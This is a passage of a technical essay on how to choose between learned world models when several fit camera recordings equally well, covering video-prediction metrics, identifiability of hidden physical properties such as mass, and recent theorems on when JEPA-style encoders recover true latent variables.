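# Criteria for selecting world models beyond fit to observed camera data

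## World models, camera data and the problem of choosing

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, often given the actions taken in it. Researchers build world models for robots, driving and games, mostly from recorded video. They usually choose between models by checking which one better reproduces recordings held back from training, but models that represent the environment quite differently can score equally well. A camera frame does not show an object's mass, the force between two surfaces or anything behind a screen, and a model may predict frames well without representing these things.

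Suppose a robot finger pushes boxes across a table while a camera films each push and the slide that follows. The boxes look identical, but some weigh half a kilogram and others weigh three. Two world models receive the finger's commanded force and the frames up to just after the finger lets go, then predict the rest of the slide. Under ordinary dry friction, heavy and light boxes slow down at the same rate, so the rest of the slide depends on the box's position and speed but not on its mass. Model A computes only position and speed. Model B also computes mass, from the force of the push and the speed it produced. The two models' predictions match the recording equally well.

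Then the robot pushes the same boxes again, giving each the same brief shove from rest. An impulse of 0.6 newton-seconds sends a half-kilogram box off at 1.2 metres per second and a three-kilogram box at 0.2. Model B can predict both speeds because it has an estimate of each box's mass from the earlier push, while Model A predicts the same speed for every box. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of much the same scene, called PokeWorld, to measure which physical quantities trained models contain.

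### Terms

An observation is whatever the sensors record: a camera frame, or a reading from a force sensor. The hidden state consists of the facts that govern the environment's future and that the current observation does not give directly. Each component of it, such as a box's mass, its velocity or its position behind a screen, is a hidden property. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the relation between world and camera as two random draws:

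w_{t+1} ~ T(· | w_t, a_t)  and  x_t ~ O(· | w_t, π_t)

Here w_t is the state of the world, a_t the action (if any), x_t the frame and π_t the camera's configuration. The frame is partial because it depends only on what is in view, and lossy because resolution and compression remove detail. Different world states can therefore produce indistinguishable frames.

A model's latent state is the internal vector it uses to summarise the observations so far. This vector need not match the hidden state. Two models are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to every observation sequence under consideration. Models A and B are equivalent for slides but not for fresh shoves. A hidden property is identifiable if the distribution of observations, together with stated assumptions, determines it exactly or up to a stated transformation, such as a change of units.

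A rollout is a prediction over many steps in which the model's own output becomes its next input. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which an encoder turns sensor data into an internal state, the model predicts the next internal state from a proposed action, and the cycle repeats up to some horizon. Early errors feed into later steps, so a model can be accurate one frame ahead but poor thirty frames ahead.

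An intervention sets an action or a variable from outside, rather than observing the value it takes. The difference matters when the person who made the recordings knew more than the camera shows. Suppose a technician knew the weights of the boxes and pushed the heavy ones harder, so that every box slid about thirty centimetres. The rule "a pushed box slides thirty centimetres" would fit the whole archive but fail when the robot pushed all the boxes with equal force. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the observational prediction as P(future | history) and the interventional one as P(future | history, do(actions)). According to the paper, logged data give the second only if no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of actions and the outcome, and the data cover the actions in question.

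Yu and colleagues count at least six research objects called "world models", from compact dynamics models for planning to video generators and engines for synthetic data. Their narrow definition requires a world model to support reasoning about what actions would lead to and how good the result would be, while their broad definition includes anything that predicts or generates future states. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the system must estimate the future and not only encode the present, describe some aspect of the external scene, and support questions about what happens if the robot pushes, grasps or opens something. A network that predicts only reward fails the second condition. The broad definition is the safer starting point for a comparison, since much of the evaluation literature concerns video predictors that would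 fail a strict version of the third condition.

### What fit measures

Fit is how closely a model's predicted observations match the recorded ones. Researchers measure it in four main ways.

Likelihood applies to models that assign probabilities. The score is the average log-probability that the model gave to N test examples:

L = (1/N) Σ log P_model(x_i)

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes log-likelihood as the de facto standard for training and evaluating generative models. Many generators do not provide it, though, and it is hard to estimate from samples. Even for image patches of 6 × 6 pixels, the common Parzen-window method needs a very large number of samples to get close to the true value. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) also showed, in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, that average log-likelihood and visual fidelity are largely independent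 when the data have many dimensions. Hidden properties may have little effect on the score, because it counts every visible detail, including the grain of the table top, and a fact that only occasionally shifts a few pixels hardly changes the total.

Pixel error takes less computation. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between predicted and recorded pixels, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) restates it on a logarithmic scale, as 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local structure instead of single pixels. All three compare one frame at a time. Squared error can also favor a blend of possible futures over a sharp prediction of one of them. Suppose a box is equally likely to go left or right and covers n pixels of brightness 1 on a background of 0. A sharp frame with the box on the left is perfect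 half the time and wrong in both places otherwise, for an expected total error of n. A frame with a half-bright box in both places matches no possible future, yet its error is always n/2. Pixel error therefore does not measure whether the predicted scene could exist.

Perceptual distance compares images by the activations of an image-recognition network instead of by their pixels. The usual version is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), and *E-LPIPS* (2019) sets out the computation. LPIPS passes both images through the network, normalises the features at each layer to unit length, scales them by feature-specific weights and subtracts one set from the other. It then averages the squared differences over positions and sums them over layers. Researchers fit the weights to human answers in two-way forced choices. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual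 Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, reported that deep features beat PSNR, SSIM and other older measures by large margins on a new dataset of human similarity judgements. This is a better measure of visual similarity, but because it is based on human judgements of how images look, it cannot distinguish two boxes that look alike but differ in mass.

The fourth measure compares whole collections of videos. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced Fréchet video distance (FVD). It passes many real and many generated videos through I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and computes

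FVD = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances for the real (r) and generated (g) videos. Because FVD compares populations, a model could produce the right mixture of long and short slides and attach the wrong slide to every box. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that PSNR and SSIM, for all their faults, do measure how far one generated sequence departs from its true continuation. They also show that scoring the context frames together with the generated ones lets FVD detect some broken continuations.

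FVD is also worse at measuring motion than its name suggests. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped the frames of a set of videos uniformly and got a score of 317.10 (lower is better). When they instead warped each frame differently and slightly less severely, the videos flickered in a way people notice at once, yet the score improved to 310.52. Replacing FVD's I3D features with those of a self-supervised video network made it more sensitive to flicker. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces the difference to the feature spaces. In I3D's feature space, directions related to appearance account for more of the distance between the distorted and real videos than directions related to flicker do, while in the self-supervised network's, the flicker directions account for more. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022)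 reports that FVD barely responds to content that repeats unrealistically over longer spans.

Better features would fix some of this, but comparing images would still not check whether the prediction gets the physical facts right. *WorldOracle* (2026), a benchmark that compares predictions with real robot executions, includes a case in which the predicted arm roughly follows the real one, but a green drawer that the robot closed stays open in the prediction. The prediction scores 80.8 for spatial alignment of the interaction and 0 for the physical outcome. In another case, the model correctly predicts that the gripper holds a yellow towel, but the predicted path is quite unlike the real one. That prediction scores 9.7 for spatial alignment and 100 for the physical outcome. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) also cites earlier work in which visual fidelity diverges from physical correctness and task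 success.

### Why held-out prediction is the default

Most researchers nevertheless begin by withholding some recordings and scoring the predictions on them, for good reasons. Wu and colleagues observe that video offers rich supervision about dynamics without manual labels, although actions and physical states often go unrecorded. Researchers don't have to weigh the boxes, or decide beforehand to test weight. The result is also hard to dispute, because two people who disagree about the physics of friction can still agree on which pixels the box occupied in frame 40. Withholding recordings also helps researchers detect a model that merely memorised its training clips, since it will do badly on new ones.

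Yu and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on such scores, but they still call the test a useful sanity check, since a model that cannot predict held-out futures at all is less likely to support anything more ambitious. They object that it measures what happened under the actions someone took, not what would have happened under other actions. When events are partly random, the test can also penalise a plausible future for differing from the recorded one. A practical problem is that raw errors are not on a common scale across models that predict future latent states without generating frames, because each model defines its own latent space.

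Fit could break the tie between models A and B if the recordings included clips in which the finger shoves a resting box that it has pushed before. Model A would then fit worse than model B. Adding such clips is often the best remedy, but someone first has to suspect that mass matters and then have a robot that can collect them. For some properties, no additional camera footage would help.

### Three kinds of hidden property

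Some hidden properties can be inferred from the history of frames. Velocity is the standard example, since it can be calculated from two photographs of a box taken a known time apart, but not from one. The drag coefficient γ in PokeWorld can also be inferred this way. After release, an object's speed falls as v(t) = v(0)e^(−γt), so speeds v₁ and v₂ at times t₁ and t₂ give γ = ln(v₁/v₂)/(t₂ − t₁), whatever the object's mass.

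Other properties require a further sensor or an action to identify. Contact stiffness, meaning how strongly a surface pushes back as something presses into it, sets the height and duration of the force peak in PokeWorld but changes the object's motion only slightly, so it is easy to detect with a touch sensor and hard to detect with a camera. Estimating mass requires an action, because video of a box at rest gives no information about its weight. It also requires a force reading or a known command, because motion after a push gives only the ratio of impulse to mass, and a hard push on a heavy box can look the same as a soft push on a light one.

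Some properties still cannot be measured. In Newton's mechanics, every object has a velocity relative to absolute space. If the same constant velocity were added to the table, the boxes, the robot and the camera, every distance between them and every force reading would stay the same. No experiment could show whether a model had the right value for this shared velocity.

Which properties can be inferred from the recorded data depends on the sensors. Stiffness, for example, may not be recoverable from past camera frames, but it can be inferred if the finger also has a force sensor. No instrument can measure absolute velocity. What a given set of observations can determine in principle is a formal question that has been partly answered.

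### What "better" can mean

"Model B is better" could mean four different things. It may mean that B is truer, in the sense that its latent state corresponds to facts about the boxes, whether or not anyone uses those facts. It may mean that B does better on new tasks, such as judging which of two boxes would tip a balance, which never came up in training. It may mean that B predicts correctly under new actions, such as the equal shoves. Or it may mean that B is more useful for control, so that a robot planning with it gets more boxes to the right place.

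One of these claims can hold without the others. A latent state can contain the mass while the forecasting part of the network does not use it, in which case B is truer but no better under new actions. A robot that nudges each box gently and looks again after each nudge may do just as well with model A. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish claims about plausible video, representation, policy evaluation, planning, policy improvement and synthetic data, and argue that papers often support one kind of claim with evidence for another. Theis and colleagues made the general point about image models a decade earlier, arguing that researchers need to evaluate such models directly on their intended application.

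Fit is relevant to all four claims but does not settle any of them. Seven other criteria could help. Identifiability concerns whether the observations and stated assumptions determine a hidden property at all. Simplicity favours, among models that fit equally well, the one with the shorter description or fewer unneeded quantities. A count of correctly represented properties credits a model for each hidden property that its latent state contains, as far as a probe can recover it. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict the property from the frozen latent state, and the accuracy of its predictions, usually given as R², is called the readout. Forecast dependence compares how much a model's predictions change with a hidden property to how much the real outcomes do. Transfer is success on questions outside the training task, including questions whose answers depend on the law behind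 the data. Persistence is the ability to keep track of objects and changes while they are out of the camera's view. Value for decisions is the quality of the choices that a planner or controller makes with the model.

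## What observations can and cannot determine about hidden state

### Identifiability and observational equivalence

A hidden property can stay undetermined however long the recording runs and however capable the network is. This happens when two different accounts of the world would produce exactly the same data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, treat a model as a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if no two values give the same distribution over observations:

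P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for all x  ⟹  θ₁ = θ₂

If the condition fails for some pair of values, the two are observationally equivalent, and every score computed from the predicted probabilities will be the same for both.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with coins. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, the long-run frequency of heads gives θ. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the long-run frequency of heads determines that ratio but not μ or σ separately. For example, heads comes up 84% of the time whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2.

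Identifiability depends on the model and its assumptions, not on the fitting method. A larger network would not separate μ from σ, but knowing that σ was 1 would let us calculate μ from the frequencies.

### A mass on a spring

Take a block that slides without friction on the end of a spring. If the block has mass m, the spring has stiffness k, and x is the displacement from the rest position, then the acceleration is

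a = −(k/m)x

Suppose a film shows the block swinging back and forth about every 3.14 seconds, which implies that k/m = 4. A stiffness of 4 newtons per metre with a mass of 1 kilogram predicts this motion, as does a stiffness of 8 with a mass of 2, or any other pair with k = 4m. A longer or sharper film would not distinguish between these pairs, because they all produce the same frames.

As with the pushed boxes, we can determine the block's mass by pushing it if we know the size of the push. Suppose the block is at its rest position, where the spring exerts no force, and someone pushes it with 2 newtons. If the film shows an initial acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the mass is 2/1 = 2 kilograms, so the stiffness is 4 × 2 = 8 newtons per metre. The same push would give the one-kilogram block twice the initial acceleration.

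Instead of using a force sensor, an experimenter could attach a one-kilogram weight to the block and film it again. The ratio k/m would fall from 4 to 8/3 if the block weighs two kilograms, but to 2 if it weighs one. The camera data alone would then be enough to distinguish the two cases, because the experimenter changed the system by a known amount.

### Linear systems

The spring is a linear system, and for linear systems the ambiguities are well understood. Write the hidden state as s, the action as a and the observation as o:

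s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t  and  o_t = C s_t

The same state can be described in other coordinates, s′ = Ts, where T is any invertible matrix. The matrices A, B and C then become TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹. An action affects the observation k + 1 steps later through CAᵏB. In the new coordinates this product is CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)ᵏTB, which equals CAᵏB because every T cancels. One model of the spring could therefore store position and velocity while another stores their sum and difference, and both would make the same predictions.

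Observations can determine a linear system's state only up to a change of coordinates. This ambiguity is mild, since a fixed linear map converts between the states of any two equivalent models. For a block of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the state-transition matrix A depends on k/m, while the input matrix B depends on 1/m when the action is a force. Watching the block move freely gives information about A but none about B.

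A change v in the initial state never affects any observation if Cv = 0, CAv = 0, CA²v = 0 and so on. Suppose two carts are joined by a spring and the only instrument measures the gap between them. Moving both carts three metres to the left leaves the gap unchanged now and at every later time. No transformation of the gap readings can recover the carts' common position, so a model can store any value for it, or none, and fit the readings equally well.

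### Why nonlinear observations are worse

A camera turns positions, colours and lighting into pixels by a highly nonlinear process, but even in the linear case, observations may not determine the hidden state. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent hidden sources from mixtures of them. If the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so it is unchanged by rotation, and rotated sources explain the data as well as the true ones. Linear ICA can recover non-Gaussian sources up to order, sign and scale because they do not have this symmetry.

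With an arbitrary smooth, invertible mixture, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take two observed quantities, x₁ and x₂, and define a new variable

z = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the values actually observed. This is the percentile rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ happens to be, so z is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, z) is therefore a set of independent sources that accounts for the data. But x₁ had no special claim to be the starting point. Any smooth blend of x₁ and x₂ would have done, and each blend leads to a different set of "sources".

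Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised this result slightly in 1999, and Locatello and colleagues proved a variation in 2019 that made it widely known in machine learning. Locatello and colleagues showed that, for any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, infinitely many invertible maps mix all the variables together without changing their joint distribution.

The rival can be built in three steps from a box's friction and brightness, assumed to be independent and each expressed as a rank between 0 and 1. The first step converts each rank to the matching value of a standard Gaussian. The second rotates the pair by 45 degrees, which leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The third converts the results back to ranks. For example, friction 0.50 and brightness 0.84 become the Gaussian pair (0, 1), which rotates to (−0.71, 0.71) and converts back to (0.24, 0.76). Each new number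 depends on both friction and brightness. A decoder that undoes these steps before drawing the picture produces the same images with the same frequencies as the original decoder, so no score computed on the images can distinguish the two.

Darmois's construction treats every observation as a separate draw and allows any smooth mixing function, so the theorem does not prove that unsupervised learning can never find hidden variables, though it is sometimes read that way. Video frames come in order, and the order contains information that is lost when the frames are shuffled.

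### What perfect prediction does force

If a model predicts as well as the whole past allows, using only its latent state, that state cannot be arbitrary. It must differ between any two histories with different conditional distributions over futures, because otherwise the model would make the same prediction for both and be wrong about at least one. *Tools for network dynamics* defines two histories as belonging to the same causal state if they have the same conditional distribution over futures. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) prove in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal states are the smallest set of states that allows accurate prediction, and that this set is unique. Any other set that predicts as well only subdivides them.

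For the free-swinging block, a perfect predictor must distinguish histories by current position, current velocity and the ratio k/m. It does not need to distinguish the one-kilogram block from the two-kilogram block, since their futures are the same. A predictor that also stores the mass distinguishes more states than it needs to, and passive film gives no reason to prefer or reject it.

The causal states also need not match the parts of the machine that generated the data. For example, a lamp could have two internal settings, resting and armed. At each tick, a resting lamp stays dark and has an even chance of becoming armed. An armed lamp has an even chance of flashing and returning to rest, and otherwise stays dark and armed. Just after a flash, the chance of a flash at the next tick is 0. It rises to 1/4 after one dark tick, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three, and continues to approach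 1/2. Because this chance is different for every number of dark ticks since the last flash, a perfect predictor needs infinitely many states, even though the lamp has only two. The predictor tracks the evidence about the lamp's setting, which is certain only just after a flash.

*Software in the natural world* (2024) and *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) both compare the minimal predictor to the process's equations of motion. The comparison is fair if it means the equations that govern the lamp's flashes, which don't describe how the lamp is wired.

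A model can also predict recordings perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen under other actions. The technician who pushed heavy boxes harder relied on weights that the recordings left out, but the problem can arise even when the recordings include everything. Suppose z is a box's distance from a mark, z′ is its distance one step later, and a controller always pushes the box back by a = −0.4z. If the true law is z′ = 0.9z + 0.5a, the box follows z′ = 0.7z. A different model, z′ = 0.5z − 0.5a, also gives z′ = 0.7z under this controller, but it predicts that a push to the left moves the box to the right. Both models fit every recording that this controller can produce. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, state the general version for z′ = Az + Ba: if the action is always a fixed linear function Kz of the state, the data constrain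 only the combination A + BK.

### What restores identifiability

The order of frames is the most readily available way to distinguish the original hidden variables from alternatives that fit single frames equally well. For example, suppose two independent Gaussian variables have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between successive frames. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Within a single frame, the sum and difference are uncorrelated, just like the originals. But from one frame to the next, the sum has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 with the difference. Independent variables would have zero correlation at every time lag, so this rules out the rotated pair. If both originals had a correlation of 0.9 between successive frames, the two terms would cancel and the rotated pair could not be ruled out this way.

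Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) with what is probably the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixtures. That proof required every source to have a different pattern of correlation over time, which Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. Hyvärinen and Morioka removed the requirement in 2017 for sources that are dependent enough over time and non-Gaussian enough. Their result recovers each source up to a monotonic distortion, which preserves the order of the values but not their spacing.

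Changes in the sources' statistics can also help identify them. Suppose the recording is divided into known segments, and each source's variance differs between segments. The log-density of a frame is then the sum of a term that is the same in every segment, a term that changes with the sources' statistics, and a term for how the mixing stretches space. Subtracting one segment's log-density from another's cancels the first and third terms. If there are more segments than hidden variables, and the segments vary enough, any rival model's variables must be linear mixtures of certain functions of the true ones, which linear ICA can then separate. In the simplest version, the recoverable function is the square, so a displacement of three centimetres to the left can't be distinguished from one of three centimetres to the right.

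The segment number can be replaced by any recorded label that shifts the statistics, such as which person a brain scan came from or which table the robot was working at. Researchers call such a label an auxiliary variable. Most of these results also require the hidden variables to be independent. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) allows some dependence among them, but still requires the auxiliary variable to modulate each one separately.

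Interventions, like the known push on the spring, can determine what observation alone leaves open. They are most useful for finding the direction of cause and effect. If two standardised Gaussian quantities are linearly related, a model in which the first causes the second fits exactly as well as the reverse. Setting the first by hand and checking whether the second changes shows which model is right. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe methods that find the direction even when the relation is nonlinear, using data from several conditions, which may come from different interventions.

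A preference for simple functions can also help choose between models that fit the observations equally well. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* relies on this preference and on assumptions about which tasks the network trains on. Under its definition, a representation counts as a world model only if it matches the true hidden variables up to a simple transformation.

### When LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables

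These theorems mostly predate current world models. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves one for a method now in use. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder to give related observations, such as neighbouring frames, similar latent states, without generating pixels. An encoder could achieve perfect similarity by mapping every frame to zero, so the method must prevent this collapse. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) does so by pushing the distribution of latent states towards a standard Gaussian.

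Klindt and colleagues consider worlds that meet three assumptions. The hidden variables are independent of one another and change independently. Their distribution is the same in both views of a pair. Each variable's next value is some function of its current value plus independent noise. The main theorem adds that the N hidden variables z are standard Gaussian, and that each pair of views follows

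z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between views. An unknown nonlinear process turns z into a frame, and the encoder turns the frame into a latent state h(z) with N components. LeJEPA minimises E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) standard Gaussian. Since that fixes the size of h, minimising the distance amounts to maximising the correlation between h(z) and h(z′).

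The proof shows that nonlinearity always lowers this correlation. Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and their successors. A part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between views. If the parts account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of a component's variance, its correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

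with equality only when the whole component is linear. With ρ = 0.9, a linear component has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.729. A component that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic manages 0.882, and its contribution to the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.236.

The lowest possible loss is therefore 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder reaches it only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The latent state then follows the same transition law as the true variables. The loss cannot determine Q because every variable has the same ρ and rotating or reflecting the Gaussian does not change it. The temporal test above could not reject the rival in this same case.

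A converse theorem singles out the Gaussian. Within the class of worlds that meet the three assumptions, suppose that every encoder that minimises the loss with uncorrelated, unit-variance components is linear. Then the hidden variables must be Gaussian. The reason is that the loss favours the feature φ that changes most slowly, and for a variable with density p this feature satisfies, up to a constant,

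φ″ + (log p)′φ′ = −λφ

If the slowest feature is a straight line, φ = az + b, then φ″ is zero and φ′ is the constant a. The equation then makes (log p)′ a linear function of z, so log p is quadratic and p is Gaussian. For other densities the slowest feature is still monotonic, so it preserves the order of each variable's values but distorts their spacing. Gaussian variables, the only ones recovered without this distortion, are also the ones that linear ICA cannot separate.

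The uniqueness claim depends on the hidden variables lying in flat space. But a viewing direction lies on a sphere, and a joint angle returns to its starting value after a full turn. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theory to such curved spaces and finds other distributions that allow linear recovery, including the uniform distribution on a sphere. The encoder's target distribution still has to match the hidden variables. For encoders trained on images of a two-joint arm, whose angles form a torus, a Gaussian target gave a readout R² of 0.493 for the arm's state. A toroidal target gave 0.996 in the five of ten runs that trained successfully, and the other five averaged 0.597.

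Part of that gap comes from representing a torus in a two-dimensional latent state. Nicollier and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which the Gaussian encoder had enough components to represent the space. With 128 intrinsic dimensions, the matched target still reached 0.967, compared with 0.795 for the Gaussian. Choosing a Gaussian target is therefore an assumption about the world, and in these tests the results were worse when that assumption was wrong.

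### The error bound

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. Let δ be the excess alignment loss, and let ε measure how far the covariance of the latent state is from the identity matrix. Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²,  where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

The formula for D follows from the Hermite argument. Moving one unit of variance from the linear part to the quadratic part lowers the correlation by ρ − ρ², which raises the loss by 2ρ(1 − ρ). Moving it to a higher degree raises the loss more. An excess loss of δ therefore allows at most D units of nonlinear variance. The second term accounts for the distance between the remaining linear map and a true rotation.

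With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, the denominator is 0.18 and D is 0.1, so the bound is 0.1 + 0.15² = 0.1225. It applies to the squared error summed over all components, each of which has a variance of about 1. For a two-component latent state, the bound is therefore about 6% of the total variance.

The same δ gives a weaker bound when successive views are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.99, the denominator falls to 0.0198, D rises to 0.91, and the bound becomes 1.83, which is almost useless for two components. Most of this change comes from scale, since the minimum loss also shrinks by a factor of ten. If the excess loss is a fixed percentage of the minimum, the bound hardly changes. That percentage is therefore a better measure than δ when using the bound to compare encoders trained at different frame rates.

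The bound requires a Gaussian world, and nobody can compute δ without knowing ρ for the hidden variables. It shows how recovery would degrade if the assumptions held, but not whether they hold.

### What happened in tests

Klindt and colleagues ran simulations that met the theorem's assumptions, and the results agreed well with the theorem. They passed Gaussian variables through a nonlinear network and trained encoders to undo the transformation. The readout score stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 hidden variables. It fell to 0.663 at 4,096, but a larger training batch restored it to 0.999, so the drop was an estimation failure.

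Further experiments broke the assumptions in several ways. As the shape of the hidden distribution varied from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform, linear recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian, as the converse predicts. A more realistic test used images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. With joint angles drawn from the Gaussian process, the readout reached 0.95. With angles from a trained controller's trajectories, it was lower and depended on the gap between paired frames. For adjacent frames, it was 0.71 for the first joint and about zero for the second. For frames eight apart, it was 0.80 and 0.78.

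Even in that best case, a linear function of the true angles explained only half the variance of the latent state. The encoder had kept much of the information about both joints but mixed it with nonlinear features. The controller's data violated several assumptions, including the Gaussian shape and the equal correlations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. It does show that, with the same arm and the same simulated camera, whether the joint angles can be recovered can depend on how the arm was moved.

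In another test, the encoder had the wrong number of components for a world with eight hidden variables. With fewer than eight, it kept some directions of the hidden state nearly intact and lost the rest. With more than eight, recovery levelled off. The true number could also be found from the covariance of the latent state, without access to the hidden variables. Adding a learned predictor between the two views barely changed the readout, which was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network.

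Nobody knows the hidden variables behind photographs, so Klindt and colleagues checked whether a linear probe could recover nine human-annotated factors in ImageNet-X, a set of natural images. LeJEPA scored 0.677, compared with 0.656 for DINOv2, an encoder trained on far more images. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because annotators chose factors that people can see and name, and an encoder could make those linearly readable for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

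The theorem does not cover the mass of a box, for two reasons. First, it requires each frame to contain the hidden variables in some form, and a frame of a box does not contain its mass. Second, it requires ρ to be less than 1, but a box's mass is the same in every frame, so ρ equals 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the square or cube of the mass correlates between views as perfectly as the mass itself. Even if the encoder received force readings, this loss alone would not favor the mass over a distorted version of it.

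### From a rotation to individual variables

Recovering the state up to rotation is enough for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner does equally well with the true or the rotated state if rotation doesn't change its cost function, such as distance to a goal. Other uses require recovering each variable separately. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup left without disturbing a knife. If one component of the latent state mixes the positions of both objects, a correction meant for the cup also affects the knife.

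No test of the latent distribution can find the right rotation, because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation. Zheng and colleagues use the parts of the observation that each variable affects, which they call its footprint. Suppose one variable affects pixels 1, 2 and 3, and another affects pixels 3, 4 and 5, making six links between variables and pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects all five pixels, making ten links. Their method, DSReg, searches for the rotation with the fewest links.

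The theorem has three conditions. The latent state must already equal the true one up to rotation, so DSReg also depends on all the assumptions of the LeJEPA result. No two variables may have the same footprint, although one footprint may contain another. For example, lighting may affect every pixel while a small object affects only some. The effects of different variables on a pixel must not cancel in a fixed proportion across all states. Under these conditions, the sparsest rotation recovers every variable separately, up to order and sign.

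DSReg works on a trained encoder. It estimates the links by fitting local linear regressions of the observations on the latent state, then minimises the sum of the absolute effects. This sum is easier to optimise than the number of links, but it can in principle favour a different rotation from the one with the fewest links. In simulations with distinct footprints, DSReg recovered the individual variables almost perfectly, while standard rotation methods that use only the latent distribution left them mixed. With identical footprints, it found the plane that two variables shared but could not separate them within it, as the theory predicts. On rendered images, it matched a rotation fitted with the true labels. Zheng and colleagues have not tested it on a physical robot.

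The footprint condition is stricter for video than it first appears. A variable's footprint includes every pixel it affects in any state. If a box can slide anywhere on a table, its left-right and forward-back positions can each affect every pixel of the table, so their footprints in raw pixels are the same. Separating the two variables would take image preprocessing or another kind of information. Zheng and colleagues suggest temporal structure or easy interventions for such cases.

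### Models that include actions

LeJEPA's theorem concerns pairs of views and does not cover the effects of actions. Zhang and colleagues extend it to a model that receives the current observation and an action and predicts the next latent state. They assume Gaussian hidden variables, linear dynamics z′ = Az + Ba plus noise, and frames that contain the whole state. Under these assumptions, two conditions guarantee that the best model recovers the state and the dynamics, up to a rotation shared by both.

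The first condition concerns how predictable each direction of the hidden state is, measured as the share of its next value's variance that the current state and action can predict. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If the largest is 0.81, its square is about 0.66, so a variable with a share of 0.70 passes but one with 0.60 fails. Below this threshold, a nonlinear function of the most predictable variable might be easier to predict than a real but noisier variable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments the errors changed smoothly as the smallest share crossed the threshold.

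The second condition is that actions recorded in the same state vary in every direction. This rules out the controller that always pushed by −0.4z. A little random variation is enough for exact recovery in principle, but it leaves the model poorly constrained in practice. If the random part of the action has a standard deviation of σ, there are models whose excess error is δ on the recorded behaviour and whose error is δ/σ² on a broader set of actions. With σ = 0.1, an error of 0.001 on the recordings can accompany an error of 0.1 on the broader set. Zhang and colleagues prove that such models exist, but they don't prove that training will find them.

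The experiments suggest that training often finds models of this sort. With no random variation, the trained models predicted the recorded behaviour accurately but were badly wrong about other actions, even though their latent states matched the true ones well. More variation improved the estimates of both A and B and brought a planner that used the model much closer to its goals. Held-out recordings from the same controller would not have revealed the difference, because they contain the same narrow range of actions.

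Someone collecting robot data can address this by adding random pushes, and larger pushes determine the model better. Klindt and colleagues similarly recommend exploration that resembles a random walk, based on the Reacher results. Neither theorem covers a box's mass. Known, varied pushes would determine the mass by the same arithmetic as for the spring, but the model would have to infer it from several frames and store it. Zhang and colleagues leave such partially observed systems to future work.

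## Simplicity, evidence and unobserved quantities in physics

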